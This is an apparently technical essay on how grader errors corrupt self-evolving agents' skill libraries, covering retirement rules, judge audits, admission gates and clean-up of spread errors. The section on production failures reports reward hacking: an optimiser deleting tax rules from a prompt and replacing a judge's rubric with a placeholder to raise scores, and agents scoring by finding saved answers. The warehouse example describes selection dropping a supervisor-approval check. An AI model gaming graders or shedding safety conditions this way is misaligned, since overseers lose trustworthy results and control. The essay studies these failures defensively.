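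In *Library Drift*, Zhang and colleagues built a complete skill cycle in which Claude Opus 4.7 solves short Python problems and writes its own skills as structured text. For each problem, the model picks one stored skill or none, and a test suite grades its program. The model then labels each failure with a short description of what went wrong. When at least three recent failures have similar labels, it writes a skill to prevent more failures of that kind.

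The system checks a new skill's format, length and overlap with older skills, but not whether it helps. It relies on later results for that. Once the agent has used a skill 100 times, the system retires it if

(successes − failures) / uses ≤ −0.10

which means a pass rate of 45% or less. The library holds at most 50 active skills, so when it is full, a new skill replaces the one with the worst record.

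Other systems test skills before adding them to the library, or rank them by past results. The table shows the effect of a wrong verdict at each stage.

| Stage | What the verdict decides | After a false pass | After a false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Which failures lead to a new skill | No skill addresses a real problem | The agent writes a skill against a problem that does not exist |
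| Gate | Whether the skill enters the library | A useless or harmful skill enters | A useful skill stays out |
| Retrieval | How high the skill ranks | The agent sees a bad skill more often | The agent sees a good skill less often |
| Revision | Whether a new version replaces the old one | A worse version takes over | The old version keeps its faults |
| Retirement | Whether the skill's record is bad enough to remove it | A bad skill stays | A good skill disappears |

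Some systems retire skills without relying on a grader's verdict. Nous Research's Hermes Agent archives skills that it has not used for a long time, and a model periodically reviews the library. A lenient grader cannot prevent archiving based on disuse, but this rule does not remove a harmful skill that the agent uses every day.

### Results with a reliable grader

Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on 40 problems held out from learning. Its pass rate rose from 25.8% at the start to an average of 58.4% over the last ten of 100 rounds. The pass rate stayed flat when the system wrote skills but never showed them to the agent. The problems came from MBPP+, which adds tests to MBPP, so false passes were probably rare.

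The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. When the agent always received the best-matching skill and could not decline it, the gain fell from 32.8 to 7.7 percentage points. Without written guidance on how to compose a skill, the gain was 18.7 points.

Retiring skills too early removed the entire 33-point gain. In this variant, the system retired a skill after only 20 uses if it had failed at least as often as it had succeeded. The library shrank to two active skills, and the pass rate ended 1.9 points lower than it began. Zhang and colleagues describe this drop as active harm, but it amounts to less than one problem in 40 and is much less clear than the loss of the gain.

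Under the harsher rule, good skills can be retired because of bad luck. A skill that succeeds 60% of the time has a 24% chance of at most 10 successes in its first 20 uses, and about a 0.2% chance of at most 45 successes in its first 100.

The experiments show that bad retirement can destroy the benefit of skills, but they don't show how much good retirement adds, because none of the variants switched retirement off.

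The retirement rule also does not account for task difficulty. If an agent solves 26% of a set of hard problems alone and 44% with a skill, the skill helps a lot, but the rule would still retire it. A skill for difficult work needs a lower threshold or a comparison with runs that do not use it.

*Ratchet* by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), an extended version of the study, adds a test on real software repairs, in which the success rate rose from 65% to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. Part of this rise may be chance, because a peak is the best of many noisy measurements. On the Python problems, even the control without skills peaked 9 points above its starting rate. *Ratchet* shares its Python results with *Library Drift*, so the two are not independent evidence. *Ratchet: How Reliable Must an LLM Judge Be to Retire a Skill?* appears to be a later title for *Ratchet*.

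*Ratchet* also proves that, with its settings, the library cannot lower the expected pass rate by more than 35 points. This limit doesn't protect an agent that starts at 25.8%, because its pass rate could still fall to zero. The proof also assumes that the grader's scores are unbiased, which is unlikely when an LLM judge replaces the tests.

### Why a lenient judge stops retirement

Suppose a system retires every skill whose observed pass rate is below 50%. Let q be the share of uses in which the skill really succeeds. The observed pass rate then has the same form as the average reward in training:

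observed pass rate = q·TPR + (1 − q)·FPR = FPR + J·q

If J is positive, the observed rate cannot fall below FPR, even for a skill that always fails.

If a skill succeeds 10% of the time and its grader has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.2, the observed success rate is 0.095 + 0.18 = 27.5%, and the system retires the skill. With a false positive rate of 0.5, the observed success rate is 0.095 + 0.45 = 54.5%, and the system keeps the skill.

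Collecting more results makes the second outcome more certain. The chance that luck brings the observed rate below 50% falls from about 16% after 100 uses to about 0.2% after 1,000.

Random errors in both directions do much less damage. If the grader flips each verdict with probability e, then

observed pass rate − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(q − 0.5)

As long as e, the chance that a verdict is flipped, is below one half, a skill whose true success rate is below half also has an expected observed rate below half. The errors bring the observed rate closer to the threshold, so the system needs more data. For a skill that succeeds 30% of the time, flipping 20% of verdicts raises the observed rate to 38%. Establishing that the rate is below 50% then takes about three times as many uses.

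The next table applies the 45% rule from *Library Drift* to graders with the same J but different errors.

| Grader | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | J | True success rate at or below which a skill retires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 45% |
| Equal errors in both directions | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 42% |
| Only false passes | 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 8% |
| Only false fails | 0% | 40% | 0.6 | 75% |

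J is therefore a poor guide to whether retirement will work, because a fixed retirement threshold doesn't correct for the constant false positive rate, whereas GRPO subtracts it out during training.

An operator who knows the judge's error rates can apply the backward correction to the observed rate. In the example with an observed rate of 54.5%, this gives the true rate of 10%. However, after 100 uses the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The correction also fails if the judge is more lenient towards some skills than others.

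The lower the success rate at which a skill is removed, the fewer false passes it takes to keep a failing skill in use. *SkillMentor* (2026) describes a system that removes a skill when its success rate falls below 5%. If the grader wrongly passed more than 5% of failures, even a skill that always failed would have an expected measured success rate above this threshold. For comparison, the judge in *EvoSpatial* (2026), a spatial reasoning system, accepted unsupported uses of skills at a rate of 9%. It agreed with its own earlier verdicts 90% of the time but with people only 84%, so asking such a judge twice would not reveal all its mistakes.

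### When the failure is invisible

In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how grading errors affect decisions to retire a skill based on its results. They added errors to a deterministic reward, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. Their main experiments used report writing without reference answers, and they checked the findings on code generation.

Skills could still be retired correctly when the grader's errors were symmetric. But once the rate of false passes, where the grader marks a failure as a success, crossed a sharp threshold, retirement stopped working, and no amount of additional data could fix it. This failure occurred in both domains and at different failure rates. Only graders with almost no false passes, such as verifiers, avoided it.

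With a TPR of 0.95 and the 45% rule, the highest false-pass rate at which the formula still allows retirement depends on how bad the skill is, which may explain why the limit can be so strict.

| True success rate of the skill | Highest false-pass rate that still allows retirement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 40% | 12% |

A judge accurate enough to detect a skill that always fails may still keep one that fails 60% of the time from being retired. Skills that fail only some of the time are probably more common, because an agent or a gate can often recognise a procedure that never works.

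Zhang and colleagues found that when the system stopped retiring skills, the agent's work got worse only where false passes also left too few visible failures for the system to write new skills. Suppose a system needs three visible failures of one kind before it writes a skill, and the agent has failed that way six times. If the judge has an independent 50% chance of passing each failure, there is a 66% chance that at least three remain visible. If it has an 80% chance of passing each one, the chance that at least three remain visible is only 10%.

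Where new skills kept arriving, average quality stayed steady, so it did not show that retirement had stopped. A limit on the size of the library can hide the problem further, because each skill added to a full library still replaces an old one and the number of removals looks normal. If the judge is equally lenient towards every skill, the worst skill still tends to score lowest, so these replacements may keep quality up for a while. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted genuine retirements separately from removals that only made room. An operator needs the same two counts, because a long period without genuine retirements could mean either that the skills are good or that the judge misses their failures.

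### Auditing the judge before deployment

*The Blind Curator* proposes a defect-injection audit, which tests a judge on work with known faults to find out which side of the threshold it is on. For the 45% rule, an operator could carry out such an audit as follows:

1. Collect about 100 pieces of work that people or a reliable check have confirmed as good.
2. Make a copy of each and add one fault serious enough to make it unacceptable. The faults should resemble the agent's real mistakes.
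3. Mix the originals with the faulty copies and have the judge grade them with the same prompt, context and model version as in deployment.
4. Take the share of originals that pass as the TPR and the share of faulty copies that pass as the FPR.
5. Choose the best skill that the system should still retire, put its true success rate into the formula, and compare the result with the threshold.

If the judge passes 95 originals and 30 faulty copies, a skill that succeeds 10% of the time will appear to succeed about 37% of the time, and the system will retire it. A skill that succeeds 30% of the time will appear to succeed about 50% of the time and will probably stay, though this result is less certain because the false-pass rate has a margin of error of about nine points. If the false-pass rate is at the low end of that range, the system would retire this skill too.

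Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so failing the audit is stronger evidence about a judge than passing it. The operator can add real failures from the agent's past work to make the audit harder. Separate audits for different kinds of work are also useful, because a judge that detects missing sections in a report may still overlook invented figures.

A judge that fails the audit needs a different threshold, a correction for its false passes or a more reliable replacement. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a system develop its own metric from small detectors for particular faults. They trained the metric to agree with ten reference items and checked it against separate items. Such a metric is easier to inspect than an LLM judge, but ten items provide little evidence about false passes. Even if all ten were bad and the metric rejected every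 one, its false-pass rate could be as high as 26%.

### Comparing runs with and without a skill

Some systems run the agent on the same tasks with and without a skill, and retire the skill if the gain is close to zero, even if its pass rate is high. False passes can make useful skills look unnecessary in this comparison, so the system may retire them.

The expected measured gain from a skill is its true gain multiplied by J, the grader's true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR). The constant FPR appears in the runs with and without the skill, so it cancels out. Suppose a skill raises success from 30% to 50%. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.5, J is 0.45, so the gain appears to be 9 points instead of 20. A rule that retires skills with a gain of less than 10 points would remove it.

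*Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a fault in this rule that remains even with a perfect grader. A gain of zero can mean that the model already knows what the skill teaches, or that it fails with and without the skill. The paper cites an evaluation of 49 public software-engineering skills, 39 of which produced no gain. For 24 of these, the agent passed every task with or without the skill. For the other 15, its pass rate was imperfect and the skill did not change it. Those 15 skills may need repair instead of retirement.

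To measure how often a rule for retiring skills makes mistakes, researchers had a language model write a task for each of many public skills. The rule retired any skill that changed Qwen3.6-27B's score by less than 10 points in either direction. It removed 57.5% of the skills whose tasks the model failed both with and without the skill. It also kept the few skills that clearly made the results worse, because they lowered the score by more than the threshold.

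The researchers instead propose retiring a skill only if the model scores at least 80% without it. They also require evidence that another model benefits from the skill on the same task. Otherwise a high score may only mean that the task was too easy to test the skill.

The proposed rule never retires a skill if the model fails the deciding task without it, so checking the decision on that same task would favour the rule. A fairer comparison checks the decision on a different task. In that comparison, the gain rule wrongly retired 45% of the skills that the model could not do with or without help, and the proposed rule wrongly retired 14%. These figures come from only 29 decisions, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 52 percentage points.

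The proposed rule is also sensitive to false passes. With the same lenient grader, a model that actually succeeds 67% of the time without the skill would appear to reach 80%. Wang and colleagues found a similar but smaller problem when Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 99 items near the threshold. About 9% of the full marks it could check were unsupported, which raised scores near the threshold by about 10 points.

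Testing a skill on more tasks helped more than repeating one task. One run on each of three tasks would misclassify an estimated 11.4% of skills, compared with an estimated 16.1% for three runs on one task. The verdict on a skill also depends on the agent's model. Across four models, 37% of skills received contradictory verdicts, so an operator has to repeat the test after changing models.

It is less clear how much harm choosing the wrong rule does in practice. Wang and colleagues deleted the skills each rule selected, ran 81 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of agent skills, and detected no loss under any rule. Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points. The choice of rule matters most for a public library that serves many models, because a skill that one model does not need may be essential to another. An operator with a single agent can archive a doubtful skill and restore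 it later.

### Testing a skill before it enters the library

Testing new skills before the agent relies on them can screen out some bad ones. In *SkillMentor*, the agent retries the failed task with the proposed skill, and the system keeps the skill only if the score improves by more than 0.5. That is a large improvement, but a skill can achieve it by solving only that task. Testing the skill on different tasks would show whether it also works for them.

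The tested version of a skill must be the one that enters the library. In *AEVAL*, the agent scored a repaired copy instead. An operator can prevent this by giving the tester a read-only copy and writing the checks before the first run. If the agent needs to repair the skill, the first result should count as a failure, and the test should restart with the repaired version.

Small tests also let through many useless skills by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and a skill has no effect. With ten runs using the skill and ten without it, the skill has a 25% chance of appearing to raise the success rate by at least 20 percentage points. If the operator tests many skills and keeps those with the largest gains, many of the gains will shrink when the agent uses the skills on new tasks.

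*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that a simulated test of a gate for admitting skills gives distorted results when it uses the same recorded baseline scores both to decide whether a skill passes and to measure its gain. A baseline score that is low by chance makes a skill more likely to pass and also makes its benefit look larger, which can make a mistaken pass harder to notice. The paper's audit of SkillsBench also found grading rules that the task prompts did not mention. A skill could gain points by supplying one of these rules without making the agent better at the task.

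*Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that even a noise-free gate measures only the new skill's contribution, so it can miss changes in the rest of the library. In one library, a skill for inserting information into memory became much less useful when the researchers removed another skill that worked with it. They measured this by removing skills one at a time and repeating the same queries. Even with 314 queries, they could estimate a skill's contribution only to within about four percentage points, while the gate was acting on differences roughly a tenth of that size.

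### When rewriting removes useful content

Skills can deteriorate without any grading errors. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) studied a model that repeatedly rewrote skills without receiving verdicts. It compared the rewritten skills with the originals and with ten versions the model had written by itself, to identify information the model would not have supplied on its own.

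They checked 1,800 items of information from 20 tasks. After 30 rewrites, items that the model was unlikely to supply itself had disappeared 49.5 percentage points more often than other items. Three further rounds of judging, two of them with different models, gave gaps of 40.7 to 52.5 points. As a control, two judges checked a skill from an unrelated task and labelled only 1.3% and 1.5% of the original items as present, so they were not accepting everything.

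This selective loss is serious because it removes the information the agent most needs to store. A model can often work out a general procedure again, but not an internal account code or an unusual exception to a company's rules. However, the study measured the loss of content, and some of the missing items may have had little effect on performance.

If a rewrite drops something from a skill, even a reliable gate catches the loss only when a test requires the missing item. The validation cases in *MedSkill-E²* similarly did not expose a faulty threshold rule. The operator can reduce the risk by editing specific lines instead of having the model rewrite the whole skill, and by keeping a list of facts that every new version must include.

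Each new version of a skill also needs to be compared with the original, because a test against the previous version can miss small losses that add up. If each revision lowers the success rate by half a percentage point, a test accurate to within four points will almost certainly miss each drop, but the same test would detect the total loss of 15 points after 30 revisions.

To find out whether grading or rewriting made a skill worse, an operator can rerun the same number of revisions with the grader switched off. If the same items disappear from the skill, rewriting alone is enough to explain their loss. If the skill gets worse only when the grader is on, the operator has reason to examine the revisions the grader accepted.

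### Successful procedures that are unsafe

A test may also pass a procedure correctly but check only part of what makes the procedure acceptable. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) separates instructions for completing a task from conditions on who may order an action and when the machine may carry it out. Successful tests can justify removing redundant instructions, but they can't justify removing a condition that the tests never varied.

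A warehouse robot's skill might require a supervisor's approval before the robot opens a gate. If the supervisor gives approval in every test, removing the check changes no test results and makes the procedure faster. A system that selects for success and speed would then choose the unsafe version. It could also admit a new skill that never had the check.

The tests therefore need cases in which the correct action is to refuse or wait. They also need to vary one condition at a time, for example by giving the same request with and without approval. A more capable model may need fewer instructions for operating the gate, but it still needs permission to open it.

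Software outside the agent that blocks every forbidden action can hide an unsafe skill during these tests, because no harm occurs even if the skill lacks the right check. The operator should record attempted actions as well as completed ones, and keep that software in place once the skill is in use.

### Choosing a gate

The available gates make different mistakes, and the cheapest one at admission can be expensive later.

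| Gate | What it wrongly admits | What it wrongly rejects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check, then retirement by results | Any well-formed skill, until it has a bad enough record | Unusual formats at first, and later useful skills for difficult tasks | Almost nothing at first, but perhaps 100 uses of a bad skill |
| Repeating the failed task | Skills that work only on that task | Skills that help more on other tasks, or succeed only some of the time | A few extra runs |
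| LLM judge without a reference | Failures that the judge cannot recognise | Sound skills that the judge misunderstands | Cheap verdicts, plus an audit for each kind of work |
| Verifier on separate tasks, with and without the skill | Faults outside the tests and small harmful effects | Small improvements lost in the noise | Many paired runs and reliable tests |
| Human review of the procedure | Faults that appear only when it runs | Methods that the reviewer does not know | Skilled time for every version |

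A verifier is the best choice where good tests exist, because it can detect a bad skill without relying on the agent's knowledge. An LLM judge should be used more cautiously, even after screening, because the screened judge in Chen and colleagues' experiments still rejected many helpful revisions. Human review is most useful for permissions and safety conditions, which a reader can often check in the text even when no test covers them.

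An operator can collect further evidence by admitting a skill on trial and withholding it from a random half of the tasks it matches. This allows a fair comparison during ordinary work. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 60%, the trial needs about 390 tasks in each half, which takes about five months if the skill matches five tasks a day. For rarely used skills, the operator will have to rely mainly on tests before admission, because the agent may never use them often enough to show whether they should be retired.

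## Tracing and removing errors that have already spread

Every gate lets some errors through, and an operator may learn only weeks later that a grader was wrong. By then the agent may have written lessons from the wrong verdicts and built skills on those lessons, so the operator has to correct the grader and also trace what came from each wrong verdict.

### From the faulty grader to the affected items

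Suppose an operator discovers that a grader gave wrong verdicts for some period. The clean-up has seven steps:

1. Stop the agent from saving new material, and list every verdict from that period, including the fails. If nobody knows when the fault began, regrade samples from earlier and earlier weeks until the error rate returns to normal.
2. Find every record, lesson, skill and training batch that the system kept, changed or removed because of those verdicts.
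3. Find everything the agent later wrote with any of those items in its prompt, and repeat the search on what turns up.
4. Take all of these items out of use without deleting them.
5. Regrade the original work with a more trusted check, such as human review or a repaired test suite.
6. Put back the items that still have good support, and delete or rewrite the rest. Recover good work that the grader wrongly rejected.
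7. Test the agent again on tasks that the bad items affected and on ordinary tasks.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also withdraws material before repairing it, so the agent cannot act on a bad item while someone is still examining it. A rebuilt item returns to use only after it passes a test and the system has repaired any affected items it depends on.

Some items that depend on a wrong verdict are still correct because other evidence supports them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, keep a conclusion if at least one unaffected source supports it. They acknowledge that this rule is lenient. For example, a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget stays in use even if the unaffected source supports only the destination. For a lesson or skill, the operator should check that the remaining evidence supports all of it.

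### What the system must have logged

These steps are possible only if the system saved the right information before anyone knew about the fault.

| What to log | What it allows the operator to do |
|---|---|
| For each verdict: the work, the score, the time, and the versions of the grader, its prompt and its tests or reference answers | List the affected verdicts and regrade the work |
| For each stored item: the verdicts behind it, the model and instructions that produced it, and its earlier versions | Get from a verdict to the item and restore older wording |
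| Each time the agent writes an item: the records, lessons and skills in its prompt | Find derived items |
| For each task: the items retrieved, the actions taken and the result | Find the work that a bad item affected |
| Rejected runs and retired skills, stored where the agent can't read them | Recover what false fails removed |

*MemShift* (2026) limits the record for a derived memory to the state of its sources, the version of the definition it used, and the model or program that wrote it. The version matters because a rule can change while the data stay the same. If an operator corrects a grading rubric, for example, every score based on the old rubric must be rechecked. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) keeps each skill's origin, revisions, audit evidence and results together, so that this history stays with the skill when it is deployed elsewhere.

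Few systems are equipped to remove errors that have already spread. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none of the 27 reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. *MemDerive* (2026) found that current memory systems rarely update a conclusion when the data it depends on changes implicitly.

### An invented example

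Suppose an agent loads supplier invoices into a ledger. It removes duplicates from one batch by keeping only the first row with each invoice number. Two suppliers use the same numbers, so the agent deletes 14 genuine invoices. The test checks only that no number appears twice, so the work passes.

The agent writes a lesson from this result: "An invoice number identifies one invoice, so delete any repeats." With the lesson in its prompt, it later writes a skill for merging the ledgers of two offices and another for calculating monthly totals.

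Five weeks later, a supplier complains about an unpaid bill, and the operator finds the fault in the test. The test gave 40 verdicts in that time. A repaired test, which compares the supplier as well as the number, confirms 39 and overturns one. The operator then uses the log to find the lesson and both skills.

| Item | What the operator finds | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The agent deleted 14 genuine invoices | Changes the pass to a fail and restores the invoices |
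| Lesson | It rests on this verdict alone | Deletes it |
| Merging skill | It compares only invoice numbers | Rewrites it and tests it on suppliers with matching numbers |
| Totals skill | It adds up rows and deletes nothing | Tests it and puts it back |

Searching for the lesson's wording would have missed the merging skill, which contains the rule only as a line of code. Deleting everything written after the false pass would have removed that skill, but also the totals skill, which was sound.

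Before rewriting the merging skill, the operator tests the agent on 20 merges in which suppliers share invoice numbers. The agent gets 3 right with both the lesson and the merging skill in place, 4 with only the lesson removed, and 17 with both removed. Deleting the lesson alone would therefore have left almost all of the errors.

Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent's memory cannot undo an irreversible action outside the system. Suppliers whose invoices are missing will still be unpaid after the store is repaired, so the operator has to find every merge that used the old skill and check it for missing invoices.

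### How much deletion recovers

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, measured how much damage remains after someone deletes the original bad skills. Their agent worked on 50 command-line tasks for five rounds and kept every skill it wrote. It solved 46% of the tasks with three hand-written skills and 62% in round three, when it had 105 skills. By round five it had 179 skills but solved only 50%.

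The researchers identified eight harmful skills in the final library. Removing them recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost since round three. Also removing the skills the agent had built from them recovered 6.7 points. One of the eight was for resolving conflicts in Git, a version control system, and the agent had built two more skills from it. With those two still in the library, the agent continued to fail four of seven Git tasks.

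Shang and colleagues call this contamination irreversible, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Because the agent never deleted anything, removing every skill from rounds four and five would restore the round-three library, with which it had scored 62%, but would also discard the useful skills from those two rounds. Removing descendants may also have discarded useful skills, because the researchers count a skill as a descendant if the faulty one was in the prompt when the agent wrote it. The agent had its whole library in the prompt, so every later skill counts as a descendant.

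An operator should save copies of the whole store at regular intervals. Restoring an old copy is crude, but it works even if the log does not show which items influenced which.

The figures are uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for success rates are about 30 points wide, and 1.7 points is only about three of 150 attempts. A deterministic checker graded the tasks, so false passes probably caused few of the faults. The agent appears to have drawn bad general advice from its own runs. A skill based on a false pass could spread in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

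#### Checking skills before saving them

Shang and colleagues try to keep bad skills out of the prompt from the start. Each new skill has to pass a format check, a comparison of results with and without it on 14 separate tasks, and a review by a language model. The system then adds the skills that pass one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the results of the whole set.

With this gate, the success rate rose every round and reached 72% with 37 skills. It reached only 62% without the comparison on separate tasks and 64% without the selection of skills as a set. Skills that are harmless alone can evidently conflict when used together.

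The agent had learned from the same 50 tasks, so these scores are inflated. On 25 new tasks, the gated library raised success from 32% to 44%, a difference of three tasks. On 200 shorter tasks, the agent scored 69.0% with the gated library, 65.5% with the ungated one and 57.5% with only the hand-written skills, so even the contaminated library helped on simple tasks.

#### Repairing derived items

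Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems by deleting or correcting source items, or changing the software they relied on. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. None did with the researchers' own method, but this follows from its design, because the method withdraws everything that the log links to the source, and the researchers gave it a complete log.

After corrections to source items, the method rebuilt and returned 45.1% of the potentially repairable items on one benchmark and 33.1% on another. Trying to repair every item would have returned only slightly more, 48.8% and 35.6%. Operators can therefore expect to lose much of the derived material, even with complete records.

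A repair that fixes the current task may still fail later. Wang and colleagues' method, which traces the error before repairing it, produced a correct answer in 128 of 150 test cases, compared with 116 for repair by an LLM judge. But the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases with their method and in 12.1% with the judge. Their method reruns only the steps that affect the current answer, which saves computation but can leave other faults in place. It also receives a list of the faulty memories in advance, whereas an operator would first have to find them.

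### Deletion experiments

A log shows that an item was in the prompt, but not that it changed what the agent did. To find out, an operator can remove the item, rerun the same tasks with everything else unchanged, and compare the results.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used this method on agents that had explored a simulated island. Thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there without an assigned task and kept notes in text files. The researchers then gave them four tasks, including building the tallest possible tower within an hour.

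Agent 7 was one of the weakest builders. Its notes contained the false belief that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them into position instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief and compared the edited agent with the original in five runs each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers. With so few runs, their statistical test gives a significant result only if one version does better in roughly 90% of the 25 possible pairings of edited and original runs, so the improvement was consistent.

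The agent had formed the belief from its own experience, without a grader. The result therefore shows that a false note can do lasting harm, but not how often wrong verdicts produce such notes. It also comes from a single agent's notes. The researchers edited three agents and tested each on four tasks, so one of the twelve comparisons could easily have looked significant by chance.

The other two edits removed true knowledge. When one agent lost its notes on how to create extra blocks, it built an average of two five-block towers instead of six. Another lost a throwing technique and took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But it did better at getting many objects up there, perhaps because it went back to carrying them. An operator should therefore test a deletion on several kinds of task before making it permanent.

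#### Making the comparison fair

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. For a large effect, such as a rise in success from 50% to 80%, about 40 runs of each version are enough for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Deleting one item can also have no visible effect because another contains the same error. If two lessons recommend the same bad method, the agent may follow whichever one remains, so the operator has to remove related items together, as in the invoice example. When a system retrieves a fixed number of records, deleting one also brings another into the prompt. Replacing the deleted record with a neutral one of similar length avoids mixing the effect of the deletion with the effect of the new record.

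An item in an agent's memory can influence the agent through its content, its score or its place in the prompt. *ReplayLens* (2026) describes a method for separating these influences by rebuilding the memory from altered histories and having the agent make the same decision again. The operator of a memory store with inflated scores could use this method to find out whether correcting the scores is enough or the items must be removed.

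#### An agent that corrected its own record

Another agent on the island caught a false pass from a program it had written. The program reported 50 successful rounds of juggling two blocks in 2.4 seconds, although a block takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall once. The agent had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. Once it noticed the impossible time, it added a delay and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

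The agent left the original claim in its log, added an entry explaining the mistake, and replaced the method in its notes. This is also a good way for an operator to correct a record, because it preserves the evidence while changing the instructions the agent uses. But the operator should check that the agent doesn't retrieve the old claim without its correction.

### Why trained errors are harder to remove

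Deleting a lesson gives the agent the same prompt it would have had if that lesson had never existed. If the operator also removes everything derived from the lesson, the lesson no longer affects later prompts.

A training update changes many weights at once, and every later update starts from the changed weights. In reinforcement learning, the changed model also produces the attempts used in the next round of training. Subtracting one update therefore does not give the model that training without it would have produced.

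The most reliable remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again with corrected verdicts, but this takes extra computation and discards everything the model has learned since. The operator can do this only if they saved the checkpoint and know which verdicts went into each training batch.

Machine unlearning methods try to remove the effect of particular training data without retraining from scratch. *Form and Function* (2026) tested one that repeats training on a recent window of data with the unwanted examples left out. The version with the larger window had the lowest error of any practical method in 40 of 108 configurations. The method can come close to full retraining only under certain conditions, such as when all the unwanted data fall within the window. They probably would not if an error had influenced training for months.

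Cleaning the text store doesn't remove an error from a model that has already trained on that text, so Zhao and colleagues handle skills stored in weights separately from those stored as text. Their repair for weights needs one set of examples to forget and another to preserve, and the model has to pass tests on both.

### Repairing the grader

Before letting the agent learn again, the operator has to find out why the grader was wrong, and it makes sense to check first what the grader received. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), the evaluators of long reports had typically seen only about 6% of the text. When they received all of it, the score for the same 20 reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the result for freedom from contradictions fell from 90% to 5%. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026) found errors that lowered scores instead. In 121 of 180 combinations of model and programming task,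 the model failed because of its output format rather than faulty reasoning.

#### Eleven failures in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven failures from several months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts, mainly for contract and compliance work. The failures include biased judges, faulty scoring software, wrong reference labels and reward hacking.

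In one case, a contract lacked required tax clauses, but a program that imported human feedback labelled it as compliant. An agent correctly reported the omission, but the grader marked its answer wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to improve its score.

In another case, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could not read the judge's replies, so it gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. These scores happened to be closer to the reference scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the useless prompt.

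In a third example, agents found saved answers on the computer and scored 47 out of 47. Without those answers, they solved 68.1% of the cases. The cheating came to light because the agents passed a case whose expected answer was so absurd that no honest agent would give it. Wahi now plants such impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Rewriting a judge's instructions helped little. On 54 software directories, the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores 25 times at first and 23 times after four rounds of rewriting. Making the judge write its reasoning before its score raised the number of matches to 28. This is weak evidence, because 28 is only three more than at the start and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories.

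#### Checks that a judge cannot overrule

Wahi argues that fixed rules should make the decisions, with an LLM judge only advising. Before a prompt change takes effect, software checks the number of edits, the output format and any instructions to read files or run commands. An LLM reviewer then reads the change, but it can't approve anything the software has rejected. If the pass rate drops after the change, the system restores the old prompt.

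Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds of optimisation. In six of those 13 cases, the reviewer had approved a change that lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. These cases support testing every change, even if a reviewer has approved it.

Deterministic checks would not have prevented the deletion of the tax rules, because a test based on the wrong label rewards that deletion every time. Such checks protect against an inconsistent or persuadable judge, but someone also has to verify the labels.

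This is one operator's account, based on one model family, single runs and sets of 9 to 100 cases, with no public code or data. It shows that such failures can happen in production, but not how common they are. Wahi did not run a comparable system without the checks, so the report does not show how much harm they prevented. The count of 13 is also uncertain because it includes the placeholder prompt, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the automatic gate accepted this prompt and a human found the problem.

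#### Building a grader from small detectors

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues tested their metric, which combines small fault detectors, on programming, database queries and report writing. Skills selected with it produced 88% to 110% of the improvement obtained with correct answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the ten reference items, the metric stopped measuring anything useful.

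The metric did not prevent reward hacking. In report writing, the skills came to exploit the rubric until an independent judge revealed the problem, which the researchers corrected with one detector. A judge then preferred the new reports to the pre-learning ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. This is encouraging, but it relies on another judge, which could miss some of the same errors as the metric.

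Separate detectors could also make later clean-up easier. An operator who repairs one can rerun it on all the saved work and see which verdicts change. But rewriting an LLM judge's prompt may shift its verdicts on any kind of work, so the operator has to regrade everything and audit the judge again.
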